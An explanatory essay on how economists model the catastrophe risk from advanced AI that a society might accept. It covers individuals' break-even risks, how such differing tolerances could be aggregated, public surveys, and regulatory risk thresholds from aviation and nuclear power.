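# Whose risk tolerance counts: aggregating society's acceptance of AI catastrophe risk

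## One catastrophe risk shared by people who differ

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make people much richer and healthier, but it may kill them. AI catastrophe risk is the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably irreversible loss for everyone, such as the permanent loss of human control over the future. Whoever builds or releases a sufficiently powerful system sets that probability for the whole population. Economists and philosophers have begun to ask how much of this risk a society should accept in exchange for the benefits, and whose tolerance should count when its members disagree.

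People have reasons to disagree about how much catastrophe risk to accept, because they face the same probability but expect different gains. A shareholder in an AI company may expect a fortune, while a shop assistant may expect cheaper services and perhaps a lost job. Someone with an incurable disease may need a medical breakthrough within five years, while a healthy person can wait. The gains may also come late. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links", the tasks machines still cannot do, will delay the large economic benefits for some time, while the harms could come sooner because damage to a single link can do great harm.

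A person's break-even risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which that person still expects to be better off with the AI than without it. Two people in the same household can have very different break-even risks, but they will face the same probability of catastrophe.

### How this risk differs from ordinary ones

People who dislike the risk of road accidents can drive less or buy a safer car, and people who dislike the stock market can keep their savings in a bank. Because they can choose their own level of these risks, within limits, society doesn't have to settle on one level for everybody. But people can't individually choose their level of extinction risk from AI. Someone who never uses AI and owns no AI shares runs the same risk as the chief executive of an AI company.

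Insurance cannot spread this risk either. An insurer collects premiums from many households and pays the few whose houses burn down, which works because houses mostly burn at different times. Extinction would strike every policyholder and the insurer at once. Money can help if AI instead takes away people's income, because they are still alive to spend it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household exposed to that danger and considers financial markets and government transfers as ways of sharing the proceeds of AI with that household.

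The victims of an AI catastrophe could not be compensated afterwards. A court can order a careless driver to pay damages, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive them. If people survived but permanently lost control, they would probably also have lost the means to enforce a claim. Any payment for bearing the risk therefore has to be made beforehand, when the gains that might fund it do not yet exist.

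Nuclear weapons also have most of these features. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) recalled the scene in the film *Oppenheimer* in which physicists calculate whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and find that the chance is very small. Jones's "Oppenheimer question" is how small that chance must be to be acceptable.

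### The terms economists use

Utility is a number for how good a situation is for a person. To judge a gamble, economists multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives expected utility. Extra consumption usually adds less and less utility as a person gets richer, and risk aversion, in the standard model, measures how quickly this falling-off happens. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a common formula for it:

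u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and γ is the degree of risk aversion. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The choice of γ matters a great deal. With γ = 2, Jones sets ū at 7, so an average American has a utility of 6 today. Doubling that person's consumption raises utility to 6.5, and no amount of wealth can bring it to more than 7. With γ = 1, called logarithmic utility, there is no ceiling, and every further doubling adds as much as the one before. (Some people also give extra weight to bad outcomes as such. That is their risk attitude, which the formula leaves out.)

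The value of a life-year, v, is what a year of life is worth to a person as a multiple of a year's consumption. Formally, v = u(c) / (c × u′(c)), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c and u′(c) is the utility that one more unit would add. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American. He starts from a "value of a statistical life" of $10 million, which is based on how people trade money against small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, this comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same $10 million to a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. This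 calculation assumes that people price large risks at the same rate as small ones, which is convenient but debatable.

Many economic models contain only one person, the representative agent, whose preferences stand in for those of the whole population. A model that represents people separately needs a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's well-being into one ranking of options. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out three classical versions. The one they name after Bentham maximises total utility, which depends on the number of people. The version named after Mill uses average utility, and the one named after Rawls uses only the utility of the worst-off person.

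A planner can apply such a rule ex ante, to each person's prospects before the risk resolves, or ex post, to how things turn out. Jones compares a policy under which 10% of the population will certainly die with one that carries a 10% chance of human extinction. Ex ante, the two look identical to a person who does not know who will die, since either way that person has a 10% chance of dying. Ex post, they are very different, because the first leaves nine-tenths of humanity alive and the second leaves either everyone or nobody. Jones's planner treats the two policies as equivalent, but he concedes that many people instinctively see them differently, which could lead to more cautious limits. Growiec and Prettner offer a reason for this instinct. People can hedge against their own deaths by having children, but humanity has no comparable hedge against extinction, so a person may reasonably accept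 a personal risk that would be too high for the species.

Finally, the ex ante Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one prospect to another, society should prefer it too. Although the principle seems almost too weak to dispute, John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that it leads to a utilitarian ranking if all individuals and the social planner maximise expected utility, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises the result. For AI, the principle implies that society should go ahead if the actual risk is below everyone's break-even risk, and should not if it is above everyone's. When the risk is above some people's break-even risk and below other people's, preferences are not unanimous, and the principle alone does not determine what society should do.

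### Jones's model

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) is the usual starting point for the economics of the problem. This short paper by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, was a working paper in 2023 before it appeared in a journal the next year. Jones asks under what conditions society should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI, given that it could bring extraordinary growth or end humanity.

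In the simpler of his two set-ups, a planner decides how long to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, everyone's consumption grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a probability δ of extinction each period. Humanity survives T periods with probability e^(−δT), and if it does, each person consumes e^(gT) times as much as at the start. The model is static, so the planner chooses T once, and all the growth and danger arrive immediately.

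Suppose the planner considers one more period. It brings everyone extra growth of g, and it brings everyone a chance δ of losing a life whose every year is worth v years of consumption. So the planner continues as long as

δ × v < g

Jones considers growth of 10% a year with an extinction risk of 1% a year. With v at 6, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so the planner switches the AI on. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for additional goods. Once v reaches 10, the planner switches the AI off. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss starts at 12% and the planner never switches the AI on. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", and the example mainly shows how sensitive the decision can be to a number nobody knows. The decision is just as sensitive to risk aversion. At the 1% rate,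 the total extinction risk that the planner accepts falls from about one in three with γ = 1 to 4% with γ = 2.

His other set-up is closer to the way people usually discuss the question. Adopting the AI carries a single, immediate probability of extinction, and if humanity survives, growth is faster and mortality may be lower. Let U₀ be welfare without the AI and U₁ be welfare with it, provided that nobody goes extinct. The planner should adopt the AI if the risk is below

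δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

δ* is 50% if success would double welfare, and a little under 5% if success would raise welfare by 5%. The same formula gives an individual's break-even risk when we use that individual's prospects instead of the planner's.

Jones's planner adds up the utilities of N people, but all N have the same utility function, start with the same consumption and receive the same gain. N therefore cancels out, and the answer is the same for eight billion people as for one. This simplification is sensible for a first model because it isolates the trade-off between growth and survival, but it also removes any disagreement about how much risk to accept. In a hypothetical group of ten, where nine people have a break-even risk of 1% and one has a break-even risk of 50%, the average is 5.9%. A planner who adopted that average would accept a 5% risk that nine of the ten would reject.

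Jones recognizes that people differ. He notes that poor people, for whom extra consumption is worth a great deal, would be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards, and that rich or very risk-averse people would be less willing. In his San Francisco talk, he explained why halving ordinary mortality would lead him to accept a far larger extinction risk and said that everyone else would do the same, before adding, "At least if we're all identical." He also said, in the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person.

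Growiec and Prettner extend this kind of model to catastrophes that come some time after an AI takes over, and they too use a single planner with a standard utility function. They warn that it isn't obvious we can infer anything about humanity's willingness to risk extinction from a typical person's willingness to shift consumption over time, which the risk-aversion parameter also governs in their model. They add that it is also unclear how differences between people would aggregate. They call the use of standard utility functions for extinction risk, including the aggregation problem, "uncharted territory", apart from a few predecessors such as Jones. Welfare economists have studied aggregation under risk since Harsanyi, but their work has not been connected to the growth models of AI.

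### Estimated, acceptable and imposable risk

People arguing publicly about AI risk often confuse three quantities. Estimated risk is how likely a person thinks the catastrophe is, and evidence can correct it. Acceptable risk is how much risk that person would take in return for the expected benefits, which depends on their values and circumstances. Economists' version of this is break-even risk. Imposable risk is how much risk a person, company or government may place on other people, which is a question of ethics and law.

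Growiec and Prettner reproduce estimates of the risk ranging from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They took the figures from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, and many began as offhand remarks, so the spread is more informative than any single number. But even if everyone agreed on the estimate, the other two questions would remain open. If two people both put the risk at 3%, but one would accept 10% and the other only 1%, they would want opposite policies despite having no factual dispute.

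An exchange in September 2026 shows how easily the three get mixed up. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, complaining that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put both into one headline, although Coxon was objecting to the imposition of a risk and Hubinger was estimating its likelihood. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* rejects the premise and treats the extinction threat as a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. A reader who agrees with Ball has a low estimate, but that doesn't show how much risk the reader would accept if the threat were real.

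People's actions also don't prove what risk they find acceptable. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all mentioned probabilities of roughly 10–25% in interviews, according to Growiec and Prettner, and all three kept building, but they might not accept that risk in exchange for AI's benefits. In his talk, Jones described their reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each leader believes that the others will keep racing, so stopping alone would remove little of the danger and mean giving up the rewards. The economist Kaushik Basu makes a similar point about companies acting alone in *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, and notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since called for slower development. A leader in that position is comparing outcomes with and without his company in the race, while break-even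 risk compares a world with the AI to a world without it, and the two comparisons can give very different answers.

A developer's willingness to run a risk also does not entitle it to impose that risk on others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competing developers who each suffer a loss D if a deployment goes wrong, whichever one deployed. A leader who takes full account of its own ruin counts D once when deciding how large a prize would justify deploying. A social planner counts D twice, because the follower is ruined too, and so requires a larger prize. The leader therefore deploys too early for society even though it is neither reckless nor mistaken about the odds. With billions of bystanders in place of one competitor, the uncounted losses are vastly larger. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones wrote that the actual companies "do not internalize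 the risks to all of us".

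## How wealth, expected gains and risk aversion set a person's limit

A person's break-even risk depends on how good life will be without the AI (U₀) and how good it will be if the AI succeeds (U₁). Without the AI, the person gets U₀ for certain. With it, the person gets U₁ with probability 1 − δ and dies with probability δ, and being dead has a utility of zero. The two options are equally good when

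U₀ = (1 − δ) × U₁

Solving for δ gives the formula that Jones uses for his planner, δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁.

For small gains, the largest risk worth taking is approximately x/v, where x is the fraction by which success permanently raises a person's consumption and v is the value of a life-year. The gain adds about x × c × u′(c) to utility, and the person stakes a total utility of u(c) to get it. Dividing the gain by the stake gives x/v. With v at 6, a permanent gain of 1% justifies a risk of about 1 in 600.

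The shortcut overstates the limit for large gains, because each additional unit of consumption adds less utility than the last. The table below uses the full formula for someone with average American consumption and a v of 6. The figures are illustrations based on Jones's utility function, not results from his paper.

| Permanent gain in consumption | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
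| 10% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Doubling | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | any risk below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Two people who expect a 10% gain from AI will have nearly the same limit, even if one has a risk aversion (γ) of 1 and the other 3. If both expect a tenfold gain, their limits are 28% and 8% respectively. When γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so someone who starts at a utility of 6 will never accept a risk above 1 in 7. With γ = 1, a person who expected unlimited consumption would accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics concentrates on values of γ above 1.

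These figures assume no growth without AI, but most people expect to become somewhat richer anyway. This raises U₀ and so lowers the limit. Jones's fuller model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year, which reduces the 14.3% in the table to 7.1%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum adds 2% background growth to Jones's simpler model, in which growth originally stops whenever the AI is off. The planner then generally runs the AI for a shorter time, and in one case no longer switches it on.

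A person's limit also depends on their own gain, which may be very different from the average. Suppose a translator with log utility thinks that successful AI is equally likely to double her income or halve it. Her income would rise by 25% on average, but halving it would reduce her utility by exactly as much as doubling it would raise it, so her break-even risk is zero. If her risk aversion (γ) were 2, she would be worse off even with a perfectly safe AI.

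### Longer lives

Better health can raise the limit far more than faster income growth. Jones considers an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. With γ = 2, the planner accepts a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also cuts ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%.

Most of this jump comes from living longer. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and the 1% chance of dying each year acts as a further discount. A constant utility of u per year is then worth u/0.02, or 50u. With half the mortality, it is worth u/0.015, or about 67u. The longer life alone would therefore justify a risk of 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25%. Risk aversion makes little difference here because extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. With γ = 3, the limit is still 26.5%.

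Someone who is old or seriously ill may hope for a much larger proportional gain in remaining life than someone who is young and healthy.

### Wealth

γ determines how fast the value of a life-year rises with consumption. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average of $40,000 a year. That gives 6 for someone who consumes $40,000 and 34 for someone who consumes $200,000.

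The effect on break-even risk is large. Suppose AI would double everyone's consumption and everyone has a γ of 2. Someone on $20,000 a year would accept a risk of 16.7%, someone on $40,000 would accept 7.7%, and someone on $200,000 would accept 1.4%. With γ = 1, their limits would be much closer together, at 11.6%, 10.4% and 8.3%, because v then rises only with the logarithm of consumption.

This is why Jones expects the poor to be more willing to gamble. But poor people will only want the gamble if they get a reasonable share of the gains, and they may not. A cleaner who consumes $20,000 a year might expect AI to make services a little cheaper, for a gain of 5%, while an investor who consumes $200,000 a year might expect her shares to raise her consumption tenfold. With γ = 2 for both, the cleaner's limit is 1.9% and the investor's is 2.6%, even though the investor has far more to lose.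 If AI instead paid each of them an extra $20,000 a year, the cleaner would accept a risk of 16.7% and the investor 0.3%. We can't tell whether rich or poor people will be more willing to take the risk until we know how the gains will be shared.

The utility function also gives absurd answers for very poor people. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that it is negative, which implies that people are better off dead. Jones notes that American living standards are about 50 times those in the least developed countries, so this would apply to a great many people who plainly want to go on living. The formula is also questionable at somewhat higher levels of consumption. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that v may not be able to fall below 1, since people would give up at least a year's consumption to live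 for that year. With γ = 2, v falls below 1 at about $11,400. The formula may be good enough to compare a cleaner with an investor in America, but it is not evidence that the world's poorest people would accept enormous risks.

### Risk aversion and the value of life

Growiec and Prettner find a much larger effect of risk aversion than Jones does. They calculate what probability of immediate extinction a planner would accept in return for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts about 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and 0.001% if γ is 2. (At one point their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%. Their table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and they use the correct percentage later on.)

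We can treat these results as the limits of three people who have the same income and expect the same growth, rather than as three assumptions about a single planner. The least risk-averse person would then accept about 40,000 times as much risk as the most risk-averse, so a policy that suited both would be hard to find.

But most of this gap comes from the value of life. Jones adjusts the constant in his utility function so that v is 6 today whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the subsistence level and set utility to zero at that level, so a higher γ also makes life vastly more valuable relative to consumption. A starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence reproduces their results, which lets us calculate the v that each result implies. The last column below repeats their calculation with v held at 6 and everything else unchanged. Growiec and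 Prettner don't report this column or the implied values of v, which are both illustrations.

| γ | Limit in Growiec and Prettner | Implied v | Limit with v at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 432 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

A v of 47,000 means a person would value one more year of life as much as 47,000 years of consumption. People who trade money against small risks of death value it far less. With v at 6, the most and least risk-averse people differ by a factor of seven or eight, which is still a serious disagreement but far more manageable. Jones's limits for 10% growth are 35% with γ close to 1, 4.9% with γ = 2 and 1.9% with γ = 3.

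Risk aversion and the value of life need separate measurements, because someone may be very cautious about money yet attach an ordinary value to staying alive. We therefore cannot infer what extinction risk a person would accept from their risk aversion (γ) alone.

Patience also affects the limit, and its effect depends on γ. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction because it cares more about later wealth. Their figures support this when γ is 1 (log utility), where the limit rises from 45% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. But when γ is 1.5, the same fall in the discount rate lowers the limit from 0.28% to 0.08%. With log utility, the advantage of fast growth over ordinary growth never stops increasing, so a patient person has more to gain. When γ is 1.5, utility has a ceiling that ordinary growth will eventually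 bring people close to anyway, and a patient person can wait for that. Patience may itself depend on the risk, since Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people become more impatient when they face a risk of extinction.

### What surveys of risk-taking can tell us

People differ in how willing they are to take risks with money. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which covers 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked each person to choose between a sure payment and an even chance of winning a larger sum or nothing. They raised the sure payment in the next question if the person chose the gamble and lowered it if not. Five such questions gave a rough idea of what the gamble was worth to that person. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers scaled the sums to the median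 household income in each country. They combined the result with people's ratings of their own general willingness to take risks.

Average willingness to take risks differed significantly in 78% of country pairs. People in sub-Saharan Africa were about a third of a standard deviation above the world average, while Western Europeans were slightly below it. Yet only 9% of the total variation was between countries, and the other 91% was between people in the same country. Some of that 91% is presumably noise, since a few questions cannot measure an individual very precisely. Still, a government that relied on its country's average would know little about any particular citizen's willingness to take risks. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) compared several international data sets and found broadly similar patterns, with some systematic differences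 between methods of measurement.

We can't turn these answers into limits on extinction risk, partly because the sums are too small. Suppose two people, one with γ = 1 and the other with γ = 2, each consume $40,000 a year and consider an even chance of winning $400. The gamble is worth $199.50 to the first and $199.00 to the second. This difference in risk aversion would lower the acceptable extinction risk for a doubling of consumption from 10.4% to 7.7%, but it changes the value of the gamble by only 50 cents. Anyone who prefers a sure $150 to the gamble must have another reason, such as giving extra weight to the bad outcome.

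The surveys could be a misleading guide to how much extinction risk people would accept, as their results on income show. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of Becker and colleagues' work, people with higher incomes tend to be more willing to take risks than others in the same country, although average willingness is often lower in more developed countries. But in the standard model with γ above 1, richer people accept less extinction risk for the same proportional gain. Both can be true because a rich person would barely notice losing a modest gamble but would lose everything by dying, and has more to lose than a poorer person.

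Extinction also differs from losing a money gamble because it kills everyone else. The standard calculation sets the utility of extinction to zero, the same as for the person's own death, but many people would also care about the deaths of their children and the end of humanity. Suppose someone with log utility considers these further losses as bad as losing their own life. Extinction then has a utility of −6 instead of zero, and the limit for a doubling of consumption falls from 10.4% to 5.5%. This counts only the person's own gain, and someone who also cared about other people's gains might have a higher limit. Growiec and Prettner also support their point about hedging through children with an evolutionary argument by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that natural selection should favour more aversion to shared risks than to equal individual ones.

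### Five people with five limits

Suppose five people have break-even risks of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. These numbers are hypothetical, but ordinary differences in circumstances are enough to produce them. The table shows one way each person could have arrived at their limit, with v set to 6 for average consumption.

| Limit | Person | Yearly consumption | γ | Expected gain if AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
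| 0.1% | Surgeon | $200,000 | 2 | 3.5% more consumption |
| 1% | Office worker | $40,000 | 1 | 6% more consumption |
| 2% | Cleaner | $20,000 | 2 | 5% more consumption |
| 10% | Programmer | $40,000 | 1 | Twice the consumption |
| 40% | Patient | Any positive-utility level | Any | 20 more years of life instead of 12 |

The surgeon is already well off and expects little from AI, so almost any risk is too much for her. The cleaner expects a smaller percentage gain than the office worker but has a higher limit, because at her income even a small improvement is worth a lot. The programmer and the office worker have the same income and risk aversion, and differ only in how much they expect to gain. If the programmer is wrong about his gain, his limit should be much lower.

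If we ignore discounting and any change in consumption, the patient's limit is 1 − 12/20, or a 40% chance of extinction. A healthy person with log utility and average consumption would accept the same risk if they expected AI to make them about 55 times richer.

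## What risk levels people and regulators say they accept

A utility function can produce an acceptable risk of 0.1% or 40%, depending on a person's circumstances. Few surveys ask people directly what risk they would accept. Pollsters usually ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, or whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Regulators have set numerical risk limits for other dangerous technologies for decades, and these limits are another kind of evidence.

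### Surveys of the public

The most direct evidence comes from the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which covered 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. The median limit for these benefits is therefore around 1%. Noetel's article doesn't give the spread of answers, so the highest risk the other half would accept might be 2% or 20%.

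A limit of 1% is very low by the standards of the economic model. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years. If we ignore discounting, 20 extra years would justify a risk of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Caring about the rest of humanity would lower this limit, but it would fall to 1% only if the person considered humanity's end almost 50 times as bad as losing their own 40 years. Some people may well feel this way, and others may have doubted that they would get the extra years.

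The word "catastrophe" is also ambiguous, and Noetel's article doesn't define it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm from AI, and counted financial losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Someone could reasonably accept a 10% chance of losing $100 billion but refuse a 0.1% chance of extinction.

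The Australians gave much stricter answers when the comparison was with flying. 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die each year. Limiting AI to 150 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people would require an extinction risk below about 1 in 53 million a year. Yet about half the sample did not rule out a 1% risk, which is 300,000 times the risk of a flight. Unless many of that half were undecided, at least four in ten respondents wanted aviation-level safety but would also have accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe.

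These respondents weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because the 1% came with enormous benefits. But people find very small probabilities hard to picture, and many respondents probably took "as safe as flying" to mean "very safe".

Noetel also reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that even a 50-year delay had majority support. These answers show that people are willing to wait for lower risk, but not the highest risk they would accept. Someone who would accept 5% if there were no alternative might still support a ten-year delay for a safer version, and so might someone whose limit is 0.1%, because 0.5% is better than 5%.

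The wording of a question can change the answer a lot, even when it involves no probabilities. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% did. The Lowy Institute offered two answers, so people who thought the risks and benefits were about equal had to pick a side, which may explain some of the gap. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research, compared with 58–61% in polls by YouGov. It suggested that its own, more neutral wording might explain the difference.

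People may also state a low limit because they distrust the companies that build AI. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Suppose a woman would accept a 2% risk but assumes that companies understate the danger by a factor of three. She will reject an official estimate of 1%, because she takes it to mean 3%. A survey would record that she won't tolerate a 1% risk, but she might accept it if a regulator she trusted had checked the figure. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats perceived risk and trust as separate influences on Americans' support for AI regulation, and surveys about risk limits would need to separate them too.

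It is also unclear how seriously people take questions about extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate extinction to their own lives. They were looking for messages that would mobilise the public, and people can believe a message without acting on it. But if they are right about why the theme was weak, many of the risk limits people state are quick reactions that might change after an hour's thought.

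### The Faust parameter

In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of human extinction a person would accept from continued AI development, and he set his own at 2%. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts Aaronson's reasoning that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk.

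This argument can work even if AI makes nobody richer or healthier. Suppose, for illustration (the numbers are not Aaronson's), that other dangers have a 10% chance of ending humanity and that successful AI would reduce this to 8%. Humanity's chance of survival is then 90% without AI and (1 − δ) × 92% with it, where δ is the extinction risk from AI. The two are equal when δ = 1 − 0.90/0.92, or about 2.2%. If the other dangers add up to only 1%, this argument cannot justify a risk above 1%, even if AI would remove them all. Two people who care equally about survival could therefore arrive at different Faust parameters because they disagree about the risk of pandemics or nuclear war.

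Häggström, a mathematician, declines to name his own figure but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He notes that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. By the same calculation, Aaronson's 2% amounts to 160 million. Häggström gives such calculations serious weight but does not treat them as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. He adds that nobody should apply a 2% limit separately to each new AI model, since the risks would accumulate.

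### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators decide on other people's behalf what risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from two industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these levels, British regulators expect the operator to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and the UK's Health and Safety Executive takes the same approach in other industries.

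A 1% extinction risk gives each of us a 1% chance of dying from it. The table shows how much exposure to these other risks would add up to the same chance of death.

| Benchmark | Risk | Exposure that adds up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial flying, actual record | 1 in 30 million per flight | One flight a day for about 820 years |
| US target for catastrophic aircraft failures | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | About 1,100 years in the air |
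| UK nuclear, "broadly acceptable" | 1 in a million per year | 10,000 years |
| UK nuclear, "unacceptable" | 1 in 10,000 per year | 100 years |

If the 1% risk of extinction were spread evenly over ten years, it would be 0.1% a year. That is 10 times the level British regulators consider unacceptable for a nuclear plant, and 1,000 times the level they consider broadly acceptable.

Even this comparison favors AI, because it considers only the risk to each individual. For accidents that could kill many people at once, some regulators use frequency-fatality curves, which set a lower maximum frequency for accidents with more deaths. On the simplest curve, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years. Extinction would kill 80 million times as many people, so the regulator would tolerate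 it only once in 800 billion years. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year exceeds this hypothetical limit by a factor of 800 million. A regulator especially averse to large disasters would use a steeper curve, which would give an even lower limit. But nobody designed these curves for billions of deaths, so such a long extrapolation probably isn't very reliable.

We also can't apply the nuclear limits directly to AI, because AI's benefits may be much larger. At the $10 million value of a statistical life that Jones uses, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 is equivalent to losing $1,000 a year, and a risk of 1 in a million to losing $10. An ordinary power station probably isn't worth much more than that to each of its neighbours. A risk of 0.1% a year is equivalent to losing $10,000 a year, and the benefits of a very successful AI might make up for that. The nuclear limits therefore don't prove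 that a 1% extinction risk is too high, though they suggest that AI would need to deliver far more than nuclear power to justify it.

### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that raises the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01%. Companies have usually preferred capability thresholds, which are the capabilities at which a model counts as too dangerous without extra safeguards. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but the agreement let them define these by capabilities. Koessler and colleagues argue that it's unclear whether capability thresholds keep the risk acceptably low, because nobody has said what "acceptable"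 means.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first choose a risk threshold, then work out how an AI system could cause harm, which capabilities would push the risk above the threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities would become the company's capability thresholds. When deciding whether to release a model, the company would rely mainly on tests of its capabilities, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable. Risk thresholds would play a larger part if the estimates improve.

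Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more risk once it has a profitable model to sell, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. This is a serious problem for extinction risk, because nobody can check an estimate against past extinctions. If the limit is 1%, a company that estimates the risk at 0.5% will go ahead, and a critic who estimates it at 10% will be unable to prove the company wrong.

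Koessler and colleagues provide a framework for choosing the threshold and call for a public discussion about what it should be. Whoever sets it will have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how to deal with uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate group to make these decisions.

Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, including how to set criteria for acceptable risk and how to decide whether a system meets them. Standards bodies wrote most of the existing rules for AI risk management for narrower systems. Experts have no stable scientific consensus, and companies' safety practices often don't fit established risk management methods. Ziosi and colleagues also note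 that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This makes a numerical limit very hard to apply, because a company can't add up the risks from scenarios it hasn't considered.

### Disagreement about facts and about tolerance

People who disagree about whether to build advanced AI may estimate the risk differently, or they may agree on the estimate but differ in how much risk they accept. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify the sources of such disputes. They used several large language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many prominent AI researchers. The models sorted each argument's premises into current facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and value judgements. They then paired optimistic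 arguments with pessimistic ones to find the premises on which the two sides clashed.

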